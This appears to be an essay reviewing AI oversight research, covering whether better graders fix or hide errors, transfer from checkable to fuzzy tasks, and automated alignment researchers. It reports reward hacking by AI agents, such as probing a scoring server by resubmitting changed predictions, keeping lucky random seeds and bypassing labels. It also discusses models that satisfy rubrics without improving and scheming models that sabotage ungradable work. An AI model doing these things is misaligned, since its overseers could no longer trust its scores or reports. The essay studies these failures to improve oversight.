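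In the invented example, if a better checker caught 95 of the original 100 errors and training fixed 90 of those, ten would remain. Half of those would be hidden from the checker, but that is only five hidden errors instead of 20. A high share of hidden errors therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model is unreliable. A model that makes one unnoticed error in a million answers is very reliable, even though all of its errors are hidden.

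Rubrics work best for known faults. A grader can check whether documentation is missing, but nobody can tell it to look for a mistake that no reviewer has thought of. Greenblatt's reviewers had this weakness, since they did well when he named the kind of cheating and worse when he didn't. A longer rubric may also give the model more ways to appear thorough.

Greenblatt is fairly optimistic about the faults he describes. He gave about a 70% chance that they would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking might not be much easier than doing the work.

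An experiment could test whether a better grader fixes errors or only hides them:

1. Train copies of the same model with the old grader and the new one.
2. Take a random sample of the work that each grader accepts, before and after training.
3. Give the samples to experts who don't know where each piece came from and have far more time than the graders had.
4. Compare the real error rates, and count how many of the errors the experts missed on a first quick reading.

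If the new grader works, real errors should fall about as much as measured ones, and the remaining errors should be no harder to spot on a quick reading. Wen and colleagues got roughly this result when they rewarded real correctness, but their reward came from an answer key. We don't yet know whether graders that are better but still imperfect can achieve it.

Such an audit would take a lot of expert time. Suppose training raises the share of accepted work that is wrong from 2% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, experts would need to examine roughly 600 pieces of work from each stage. If each piece took two and a half hours, as did the olympiad solutions that mathematicians graded for Pandit and colleagues, the two samples would take about 3,000 hours.

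On a fuzzy task, even an expert audit might not be enough. If the experts make the same systematic mistakes as the grader, they will approve the same bad work however long they spend on it, and the audit will wrongly show that training succeeded. A more convincing test would use questions whose answers became known later by independent means.

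## Do methods and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones?

If graders and models share blind spots on a fuzzy task, training on the graders' verdicts may hide errors. Developers could instead train on tasks they can check and hope that the benefits carry over. The model's skill could carry over, and so could the method that researchers used to train or oversee it.

A skill carries over if, for example, a model that practises mathematics also gets better at criticising research plans. A method carries over if researchers choose it because it scored well on mathematics and then find that it also works on research plans. Either can happen without the other. A method for learning from unreliable labels might work in every subject, even if a model that learns mathematics this way gets better only at mathematics. Conversely, practice in mathematics might improve a model's judgement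 generally, even though the training needs an answer key and so couldn't be repeated on research plans.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Early evidence on whether skills carry over was encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is useful for oversight because people can label easy questions cheaply and accurately.

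But the experiment varied how difficult the questions were, not how fuzzy they were. Experts agree on the answers to both primary-school and university science questions. Easy examples may show a model what kind of answer people want, so that it can use knowledge it already has on harder questions. That would not help much if people disagree about what a good answer is.

### Practising mathematics, then holding a conversation

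Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the effect of mathematics training on a model's other abilities depends on the kind of training. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to keep or improve those abilities, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some.

Most such comparisons make it hard to tell why a skill did or didn't carry over, because mathematics training and conversation training usually differ in both the questions and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training as an assistant, on 5,000 questions each. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a key, or from a reward model, which was trained to predict human preferences and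 had no access to a key.

| Questions | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, mostly science | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects, mostly science | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
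| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised this rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some benefit carried over to conversation. Training on chat raised it about twice as much. Switching to a reward for quality while keeping the mathematics questions added only four points, which suggests that such a reward helps mainly when the questions leave room for better and worse replies.

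Some of what carried over may have little to do with mathematics. On a second conversation test, about a quarter of the model's replies hit the length limit before mathematics training, and only 3% did afterward. A model that has learned to stop after answering will win more comparisons, even if its advice is no better.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already behaved as an assistant. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its conversation score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. This fits the idea that the larger gain from mathematics training in the first experiment came mostly from learning to behave like an assistant. However, the Llama model also improved less in mathematics (3 points instead of 8), so it had less new skill to carry over.

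More of the same kind of training on checkable questions did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on conversation.

Skill moved easily in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, although only about 4% of the chat questions were about mathematics. One explanation is that short training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If so, we can't learn from these experiments whether much longer training on checkable tasks would build new judgement.

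The advantage of chat training could also be partly due to bias, because a reward model that predicts human preferences may have the same biases as the model that judges the replies. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge from Google, the scores were lower but the models ranked in the same order. On the second conversation test, most of the advantage remained after correcting for length and formatting. These checks make bias a less likely explanation, although both judges could still share a bias.

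The chat questions are also fairly easy to judge. One asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. People may disagree about the best reply, but they can usually recognise a poor one.

### Rewarding the fuzzy task itself

Developers don't have to rely on transfer from checkable tasks if they can find a usable reward for the fuzzy task itself. No program can check open-ended writing, and according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised without such a check tend to write fluently but badly. Its approach is to train a reward that recognises expert writing.

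*Rubric Curriculum RL* tests rubrics on short fiction. When the rubric stayed fixed, the model's training reward rose almost to its maximum, but its stories' win rate against the original model's stories stopped improving after some early gains. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric without writing better stories, much as the models in the previous section learned to satisfy their evaluators.

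The proposed remedy changes the target during training:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.
3. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the rubric.
4. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%.

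The stories compete with one another, so the model can't raise its score just by making every story satisfy the same rubric item. It has to keep attending to something new. On one fiction benchmark, the trained model's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training with a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved answers to health questions.

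The two kinds of training produced nearly equal scores, 80.9 and 80.3, on a benchmark that rated each story separately. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how it is measured, which is a common problem when a task has no answer key.

This is real progress on a fuzzy task, made without any transfer from mathematics. It required a judge that could recognise the better of two stories, and a model that can do that may not be able to tell which of two safety arguments is sound.

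### Will broad training be enough?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects skills to carry over much more widely. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with the earlier stage in which language models learn to predict text. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow set of texts, mostly fiction as he recalls, and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and generalised much better. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

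Amodei claims that developers already see "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He has a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to do everything verifiable but only part of the rest. When Patel pressed him, he did not describe the observations behind his claim. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, but adds that models work less well on tasks unlike those in their training.

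Bowkis and colleagues reply that direct training is a simpler explanation for models' success on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. People can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on writing itself, using human feedback or the models' criticism of their own work. A model's good writing is therefore poor evidence that it learned to write by practising on checkable tasks. Direct training would not explain success at research judgements that people systematically get wrong, because the feedback would be wrong too.

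The experiments with separate questions and rewards support this reply, since most of the improvement in conversation needed a reward for good conversation. But they are very small compared with the training Amodei has in mind. The reply also removes only one piece of evidence for his view, and doesn't show that broad training fails to improve judgement.

A fairer test would train two copies of a large model, one on a wide range of checkable tasks and the other on very few, and reward neither for open-ended work. Researchers could then compare them on fuzzy questions that someone had settled by other means. They can't use commercial models for this test, because developers train those models with many kinds of reward.

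Even if skills have carried over so far, they may stop doing so as models improve. A commenter on Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* points out that people who write proofs also explain them in ordinary language, so a model can learn from human writing how the two fit together. No such examples exist for work beyond human ability, so the model would have to learn what a good explanation is from people's preferences, which the commenter considers a much less reliable guide.

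Developers could choose a checkable task that closely resembles the target. Bowkis and colleagues imagine wanting a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. We could train the first model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since its predictions are easy to score. It might learn what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may instead learn to predict the results of bad tests, and it would score just as high.

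### Nine agents looking for a better method

The most detailed evidence about methods comes from Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how AI agents raised performance gap recovered (PGR) from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR score.

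The researchers then tried some of the agents' methods on two new tasks, in which the model had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | Original task, chat preferences | PGR 0.97 |
| Best method | Judging mathematics solutions | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | Judging programs | PGR 0.47 |
| Another leading method | Judging mathematics solutions | PGR 0.75 |
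| Another leading method | Judging programs | Made performance worse |
| A method with PGR 0.78 on the original task | Chat preferences, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

The best method still did twice as well on coding tasks as the best human-tuned method. The other leading method failed on them because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

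The two published accounts disagree about which method the production test on Claude Sonnet 4 used. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies one that had scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, the disappointing result is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The production failure is still informative, because the researchers could see where the method broke down. It combines each label from the weak teacher with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose that the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time, but the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. The combined chance that A is better is then

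0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

so the method overturns the label. If the strong model gives A a 48% chance, the combined figure is about 68%, and the label stands. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's opinions were too weak to correct the labels usefully.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's real opinions because they asked it to answer with only "A" or "B". Letting it reason first might have worked better. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models and carry over only where those features recur.

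None of these tests went from a checkable task to a fuzzier one. The agents searched for methods on chat preferences, the fuzziest of the three tasks, and the researchers then tried those methods on mathematics and code. The gain on chat preferences was large, whereas Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on a similar task. But the agents achieved it with a server that compared every submission with recorded human preferences, and no such server could exist for a safety argument about a future model.

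The researchers also adjusted the methods' settings for mathematics and code, but not the methods themselves. This is reasonable when a task has an answer key. On a fuzzy task, nobody would know which settings worked, so a method that needs adjusting for each new task may carry over less well than these scores suggest.

### How the agents tried to beat the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

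- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it.
- In programming, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which were correct. They also grouped the programs by which model had written them, because some models were right more often.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the score rose. This revealed the right answer to that question.
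- Some tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in several hundred hours.

Running the programs matters most for the argument against trusting proxy tasks. The experiment was meant to measure how well a strong model can learn from bad labels, but because programs are easy to check, an agent could ignore the labels and still score well by running them. This method would be useless for judging research strategy, where there is nothing to run.

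Testing on new questions may not reveal that a method exploits patterns in the data. The mathematics and programming tasks each came with a second, harder set of problems, and the methods that exploited such patterns did well on those too. The agents therefore searched on chat preferences, where the researchers had found fewer shortcuts.

A search can also overstate success even if the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and random error typically moves each score by about three points. The best score will be about eight points too high on average, because the agent picked the method with the luckiest error. A test on fresh data removes this error. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several subjects at once, then testing the best method on data the agents never used.

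Anthropic draws a limited conclusion that fits the study's results well, saying that most alignment problems are less neat than one with a single objective score. It also hopes that a general weak-to-strong method would make fuzzier work possible, but that depends on a kind of transfer the study did not test.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took several of these precautions in an August 2026 follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), privacy violations and compliance with harmful requests.

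For each failure, the agents worked with three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (perfect − untrained)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 37% but the geometric mean is 29%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This discourages methods that do well on only one benchmark.

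The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also kept back a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The results carried over in several ways:

- The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.
- The gains remained when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.
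- The chosen methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the open-ended audits, which use one AI system to provoke another.

When the agents could use only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This suggests that a method which succeeds on several different proxy tests is more likely to work on a new one. But all of these tests concerned the same known failure, so the new test was fairly similar to the old ones.

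Methods with similar benchmark scores could also behave differently in the audits, so the benchmarks alone could not show which method to prefer. In two extra searches, the researchers required the agents to propose more novel methods. These matched or beat the ordinary methods on the benchmarks, but in the audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

The safeguard against damaging a model's other abilities was also weak. A method failed only if it lowered a score by more than chance could explain, which in practice meant a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although each lowered the score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

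In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. Unlike the April production test, this was a clear success on a large commercial model. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65% probably overstates how well the result would hold elsewhere.

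Cheating was less common than the April study might suggest. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them for rerunning the same training to get a luckier score. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

The audits were partly fuzzy, because no formula defines when a reply becomes sycophantic or deceptive, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both ran and judged them. However, a careful reader can usually recognise these failures in a transcript, and the study did not ask agents to detect a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are new or too rare in today's models.

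### A year of work on hard fuzzy tasks

Leike's team at Anthropic focused its oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike guesses that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help.

The essay does not give scores or name the tasks, so the failure is hard to interpret. His guess could be true in at least two ways, which have different implications.

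One problem is that people label the tasks they can judge quickly. Suppose the labels record individual preferences, and even a perfect predictor would match only 75% of them. If a model's first impression already matches 74%, an oversight method can add at most one percentage point. A lack of progress on this task would be weak evidence about tasks such as finding a subtle flaw in a safety argument, where reasoning should help a great deal but reliable labels are scarce.

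The other explanation is that reasoning does help, but the labels are too poor to show it. Suppose the labels are quick human judgements on 100 comparisons, and 20 of them are wrong. A model that copies these judgements would score 100% against the labels, although it is right only 80% of the time. A more careful model that is right 95% of the time would score at most 85%, because it would disagree with at least 15 of the wrong labels. An experimenter would conclude that careful reasoning had made the model worse.

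Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking experts to spend far longer on a sample of the labels. If the experts rarely change their minds, the tasks probably leave little room for reasoning. If they often change their minds and then agree with one another, the original labels were the problem. If they still disagree, the extra time has not produced reliable labels.

To work around such tasks, Leike suggests that researchers could write a rubric for fuzzy work, let a model optimise against it, and revise the rubric until it is hard to cheat. Models could also try many ideas without judging well which are promising, then repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch lucky results, but if the measure was badly chosen, every repetition would have the same flaw. Revising a rubric has a similar limit, because someone must first notice that work satisfying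 the rubric is still bad.

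## When does success on a checkable task justify confidence about a fuzzy one?

Researchers can score an oversight method only on tasks where somebody knows the answers, so confidence about other tasks has to come from extrapolation. How far a result extends depends more on the choice of tasks than on the number of successful experiments.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same results

An invented example shows why. Let r be the cost of producing an answer divided by the cost of checking it to some fixed accuracy. At r = 100, checking costs a hundredth as much as doing the work, and at r = 1 it costs the same. Consider two hypotheses about how much an oversight method improves a judge's accuracy:

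- **Hypothesis A:** the method adds 20 points at any r.
- **Hypothesis B:** the method adds 10 × log10(r) points, so the gain shrinks by 10 points each time r falls tenfold.

| r | Gain under A | Gain under B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose researchers use proxy tasks with r between 50 and 200. On each task they collect 400 judgements with the method and 400 without it, and accuracy rises from about 60% to about 80%. The 95% margin of error on that gain is about six percentage points, so they can't tell whether the true gain is 17, 20 or 23 points.

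More tasks of the same kind hardly help. At r = 100 both hypotheses predict exactly 20 points, so no number of judgements there could distinguish them. Comparing a task at r = 50 with one at r = 200 could reveal the six-point difference that B predicts, but an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 7,000 judgements and two tasks that were alike in every other way. At r = 3 the predictions are 15 points apart, and a little over 300 judgements would be enough.

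Someone who considers A and B equally likely should expect a gain of 10 points at r = 1, the average of 20 and 0. Any number of successes at r = 100 would leave that estimate unchanged.

A test at r = 3 would not settle everything either. The method might add 20 points whenever r is at least 2 and nothing below that, and the result at r = 3 would then look just like A. Other factors matter too, since judges may share mistakes on one task but not on another with the same r. Nobody can calculate r exactly on a fuzzy task, because there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of a check.

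Real proxy tasks probably cluster at high values of r. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that capability tests have a similar bias, and suggests that this makes models look more capable than they are. Many benchmark tasks let developers make a change, see whether the score rises and try again, so they are also good training tasks. Models may therefore be unusually skilled at the kinds of task that researchers use for testing. The essay's evidence that models do worse on manually graded work is anecdotal. But if the essay is right, an experiment that compares high and low values of r should use tasks on which the models have had similar amounts of training.

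### What a proxy has to get right

Bowkis and colleagues set out three conditions for relying on a model that developers trained on a proxy task:

1. Performance on the proxy and the target is tightly coupled, so a model that does well on one reliably does well on the other.
2. This coupling survives the move from training to deployment.
3. Performance itself survives the same move.

In their honesty example, the proxy is predicting test results and the target is designing sound experiments. With invented numbers, the conditions could fail in quite different ways after deployment:

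| | Correct predictions of test results | Sound experiments |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 90% | 80% |
| Deployment, all conditions hold | 90% | 80% |
| Deployment, performance falls but coupling holds | 60% | 50% |
| Deployment, coupling breaks | 90% | 40% |

Developers can observe only the column of predictions. If performance falls on both tasks, they can see the drop from 90% to 60%. But if performance on one task no longer tracks performance on the other, perhaps because newer models are dishonest in ways that the old tests don't measure, the predictions are as good as ever and developers see no sign of a problem.

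Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment than about whether the proxy was coupled to the target in the first place. They point to techniques such as online learning, which continues training on data from deployment. This training could restore a falling score on the proxy, but it would not reveal broken coupling unless the new data included reliable scores for the target.

The same conditions apply to tests of an oversight method, with the method's gain in place of the model's performance. If debate adds 20 points on reading comprehension, that result justifies confidence about safety arguments only if debate's gain on the first task reliably predicts its gain on the second.

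### The circle, and how to get out of it

To measure coupling, researchers need to score both the proxy and the target, but they use a proxy because they can't score the target. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address this. Researchers could learn to predict how models generalise, or find a better way to evaluate the target and use it to validate the proxy.

One suggestion is to evaluate the target with scalable oversight, but this risks circular reasoning again. The evidence that an oversight method works comes mostly from proxy tasks, so researchers would be using a method validated on one proxy to validate another.

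It is easier to test whether a checkable task is a good proxy for a fuzzy one when experts can score the fuzzy task, even slowly. Suppose specialists need 40 hours to judge a research plan properly. Collecting thousands of these judgements to train a model would be impractical, but 50 would take 2,000 hours and could show whether models that do better on the proxy also write better plans. If so, developers could train on the proxy and repeat the audit occasionally. Like any expert audit, this fails if the specialists are systematically wrong.

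### Why failure usually tells us more

Failure on an easily checked task is usually evidence that a method will do badly on harder ones. If people can't use the method to find errors when the evidence is in front of them, they will probably do no better when the evidence is vague. Success is weaker evidence that the method will do well on harder tasks, because a method that depends on easy checks will also succeed on the easy task.

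Suppose 30% of proposed methods work on fuzzy tasks. Of those methods, 95% also work on a particular crisp task, but so do 60% of the methods that don't work on fuzzy tasks. Out of 1,000 methods, 285 work on both and 420 work only on the crisp one. A method that passes the crisp test has about a 40% chance of working on fuzzy tasks (285/705). If it fails the test, its chance is only about 5% (15/295).

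So success raises the estimate by 10 percentage points and failure lowers it by 25. Success moves it less because 60% of useless methods also pass. If only 20% of them passed a more demanding test, success on that test would raise the estimate to 67%. Success therefore deserves more weight when a method that relied on easy checks would probably have failed.

The rule about failure has exceptions. The Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise, is meant for questions of judgement. If people with calculators used it on multiplication, it would add nothing, because they would already have the right answers. That result would be little evidence about whether the method helps with a policy forecast. The same is true of any test on which people already score close to the maximum without help.

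A method may also fail because it was poorly implemented, even if the idea behind it is good. Parrish and colleagues' short debates about stories did not help judges, but later, more elaborate debates did. Methods also don't always work better on tasks with definite answers. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, weak supervision worked worse on chess than on many language tasks. Before treating a failure as evidence against using a method on fuzzy tasks, researchers need some reason to think that the cause of the failure would be present there too.

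### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith wants to shorten the extrapolation. He would first automate alignment research that experiments can test, then do a lot of it to improve how people evaluate conceptual research. He denies that this is circular, arguing that developers similarly might not need to do much physics themselves to build an AI system that does physics.

Carlsmith's plan uses both output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To decide whether to trust a string theory textbook, a reader can try to follow its claims, which is output-focused, or look at its authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews, which is process-focused. He thinks most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligent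 system would be much weaker evidence, because the system could more easily have invented it.

AI systems could improve output-focused evaluation by running many experiments on debate and similar methods. But Carlsmith doubts that online gig workers could judge new string theory, even if the work were split into small parts and AI systems debated each point. Physicists might have the same trouble judging string theory beyond human ability. He thinks it is substantially easier to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which is all his plan requires at first.

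Researchers doing process-focused evaluation could study how models generalise from easier tasks to harder ones. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3.

In the invented example, suppose researchers test an oversight method at r = 100, 30 and 10 before anyone relies on it at r = 3. Hypothesis A predicts a gain of 20 points each time, while B predicts 20, 15 and 10. A steady decline would suggest that the method may help less at r = 3. Even a hundred tests at r = 100 couldn't show this, because both hypotheses predict the same gain there.

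The plan depends on models not manipulating the evidence. A scheming model could do its best on every problem that people can grade while sabotaging the rest, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his test does not work on such models. He hopes that early automated researchers won't scheme, or that developers will detect it if they do.

Such confidence also requires the pattern to continue beyond the last level that people can grade. Experts would still agree on the answer to a harder physics problem, so success there may not extend to deciding which threats a safety plan should cover. Carlsmith suggests starting with narrow philosophical questions on which specialists agree, but concedes that experiments are harder in philosophy and futurism because the right answers are harder to obtain.

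Bowkis and colleagues point out a further limit on any step-by-step approach, which is that developers can currently test alignment techniques reliably only on models weaker than people. Those models are often easy to catch because they write out their intentions while reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. A steady trend in the test results may therefore not continue once models stop making such mistakes.

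### Predicting how models generalise

With a good enough theory, researchers would not need to score the target. An engineer can predict how much weight a new bridge will hold because the same laws govern bridges that people have already tested. Similarly, if researchers knew why the gain from an oversight method depends on r, they could calculate the gain at r = 1 without testing the method there.

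Inferring success on a fuzzy task from success on a checkable one assumes that whatever explains the success also operates on the fuzzy task. Suppose debate helps judges because they verify one decisive fact. A theory based on this could predict results very accurately for arithmetic, code and stories but still fail on ethical questions that no single fact decides.

A theory would deserve more trust if it predicted surprising failures in advance. For instance, researchers could use it to forecast which of 20 new methods would work on an untried kind of task. If someone had predicted before the experiment that weak supervision would do badly on chess puzzles, the prediction would have been better evidence for their theory than an explanation offered afterwards.

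Carlsmith adds that tools for examining a model's internal workings could supply evidence missing from its behaviour. In the extreme case, developers might see that a model was trying its hardest to produce good research, even if they could not judge the research. This would greatly reduce the worry about sabotage. But a model that is trying its hardest can still have bad judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues' main argument concerns errors that arise without scheming.

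### A researcher whose work people can read

Jan Leike would avoid much of the extrapolation by setting a more modest goal. He has held this view since at least March 2022, when he published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) covers a similar plan at OpenAI, where a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever intended to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

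*Alignment is not solved* argues that people don't have to align a superintelligent system directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could understand the model's work because it would be at human level in their own field. If people can work out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too. It predicts that this model will emerge through many small improvements to existing ones, so developers could adapt their safeguards as they go.

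The argument holds only if people can reliably find the errors in a piece of research by reading it. Reviewers at the *BMJ* could presumably understand the papers they received, but they found only about three of the nine major errors in each. Carlsmith also notes that people who judge a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. They may lack this evidence for an AI system, in which case they have to catch more errors by reading its work.

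It also depends on a "human-level" model being human-level at the whole job. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but not the research judgement. A model could become far better than people at experiments while its judgement was still worse than theirs. There might then be no stage at which people could both follow all its work and trust its choices.

If AI systems can't learn research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, Leike's fallback is for people to keep choosing the ideas and hand the engineering to AI. He says these choices take up only a very small share of his team's research time.

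Suppose judgement takes up 5% of researchers' time. If AI systems did everything else instantly, researchers could complete 20 times as many projects, but they would spend all their time on judgement. Any systematic flaw in that judgement would affect 20 times as much research. This large gain in speed would require people's judgement to be good enough, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt, but it would not require AI systems to extend their skill to fuzzy tasks.

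Commenting on the experiment with nine AI agents, Leike wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He hopes the agents' work on weak-to-strong supervision will help with such research. For that to happen, the methods they developed would have to carry over from a measurable problem to ones that are harder to measure.

### Small judgements inside crisp work

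Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis and others, challenged Leike's plan in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, the same mistake could spread through the whole field with nobody able to catch it.

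Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expects a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When people notice that the models keep making a mistake, they can change the instructions to avoid it. This depends on people noticing the mistake, so it works for a recurring statistical error that a careful reader would recognise, but not for a mistaken theory that the readers also hold.

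Pfau also argued that nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts of research and check only those. Even a well-defined task such as writing code involves dozens of small judgements, too many to check.

Leike replied that most of these judgements arguably don't matter much. He may be right, but a few important ones can spoil a result. Suppose a project involves 200 small judgements, and only ten of them could change its conclusion. If the model has an independent 5% chance of getting each of those ten wrong, the chance that it gets at least one wrong is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A reviewer who checked 50 of the 200 at random would see only two or three of the ten on average.

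If five independent teams repeated the project and made the judgements afresh, they would expose some of these errors, because their conclusions would often differ when one team had made a serious mistake. But five copies of the same model might all make the same mistake and agree. Leike's reply therefore works only if the important judgements are few and easy to identify, or if the checkers' errors differ from the model's.

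They also disagreed about what happens as models improve. Leike said that a human-level automated researcher would not have to generalise far beyond human ability, because developers could collect examples from alignment researchers. He said the automated researcher would have to work out how to go much further.

Pfau was more concerned that models would become good in ways that people can't follow. New PhD students mostly rely on calculations and on experiments that follow from earlier work. Established researchers have seen far more research and have a sense of what will be useful that they find hard to explain. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could quickly develop its own such sense. People would then have to let it choose research directions for reasons they couldn't examine, or overrule it and lose much of the benefit.

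A track record could help with part of this dilemma. If 40 of 100 directions that a model chose led to measurable improvements, compared with 20 of 100 that people chose, people would have good reason to follow its choices on similar problems, even without an explanation. But the record would cover only directions whose success people could measure, so it would be much weaker support for the model's prediction that a certain line of research will keep a future system safe.

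## How can a test withhold cheap checks and still be scored?

To test an oversight method on work that is laborious to check, an experimenter has to know the right answers, but the overseer must not be able to see them or easily work them out. These requirements conflict because the overseer may be able to get an answer the same way the experimenter did. For example, if the answer came from a textbook, the overseer may be able to find it with a web search.

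Experimenters can withhold easy checks from the overseer and still score the test if they have information the overseer lacks. They might consult specialists, know what happened later, or have planted the error themselves. Each of these methods takes time or money, and the information can leak.

### Questions for specialists, judged by outsiders

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which tracks models' scores on the 198 hardest questions, reports that experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even though the non-experts could search the web. Guessing would give 25%, so searching did not help them much.

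The answer key has to be more reliable than a single expert, since experts miss the listed answer about a third of the time. Each question's writer supplies the answer, and other specialists check it. GPT-6 Astra now matches the key 96.3% of the time, so the key is probably mostly right, unless the answers were in its training data.

A model this accurate also makes GPQA harder to use. In sandwiching, the model should know more than the judges but less than the experts, and GPT-6 Astra no longer falls between them. Judges working at home could paste a question into a chatbot and get an answer nearly as good as the answer key. Experimenters therefore have to control which AI systems judges can use, as well as what they can look up.

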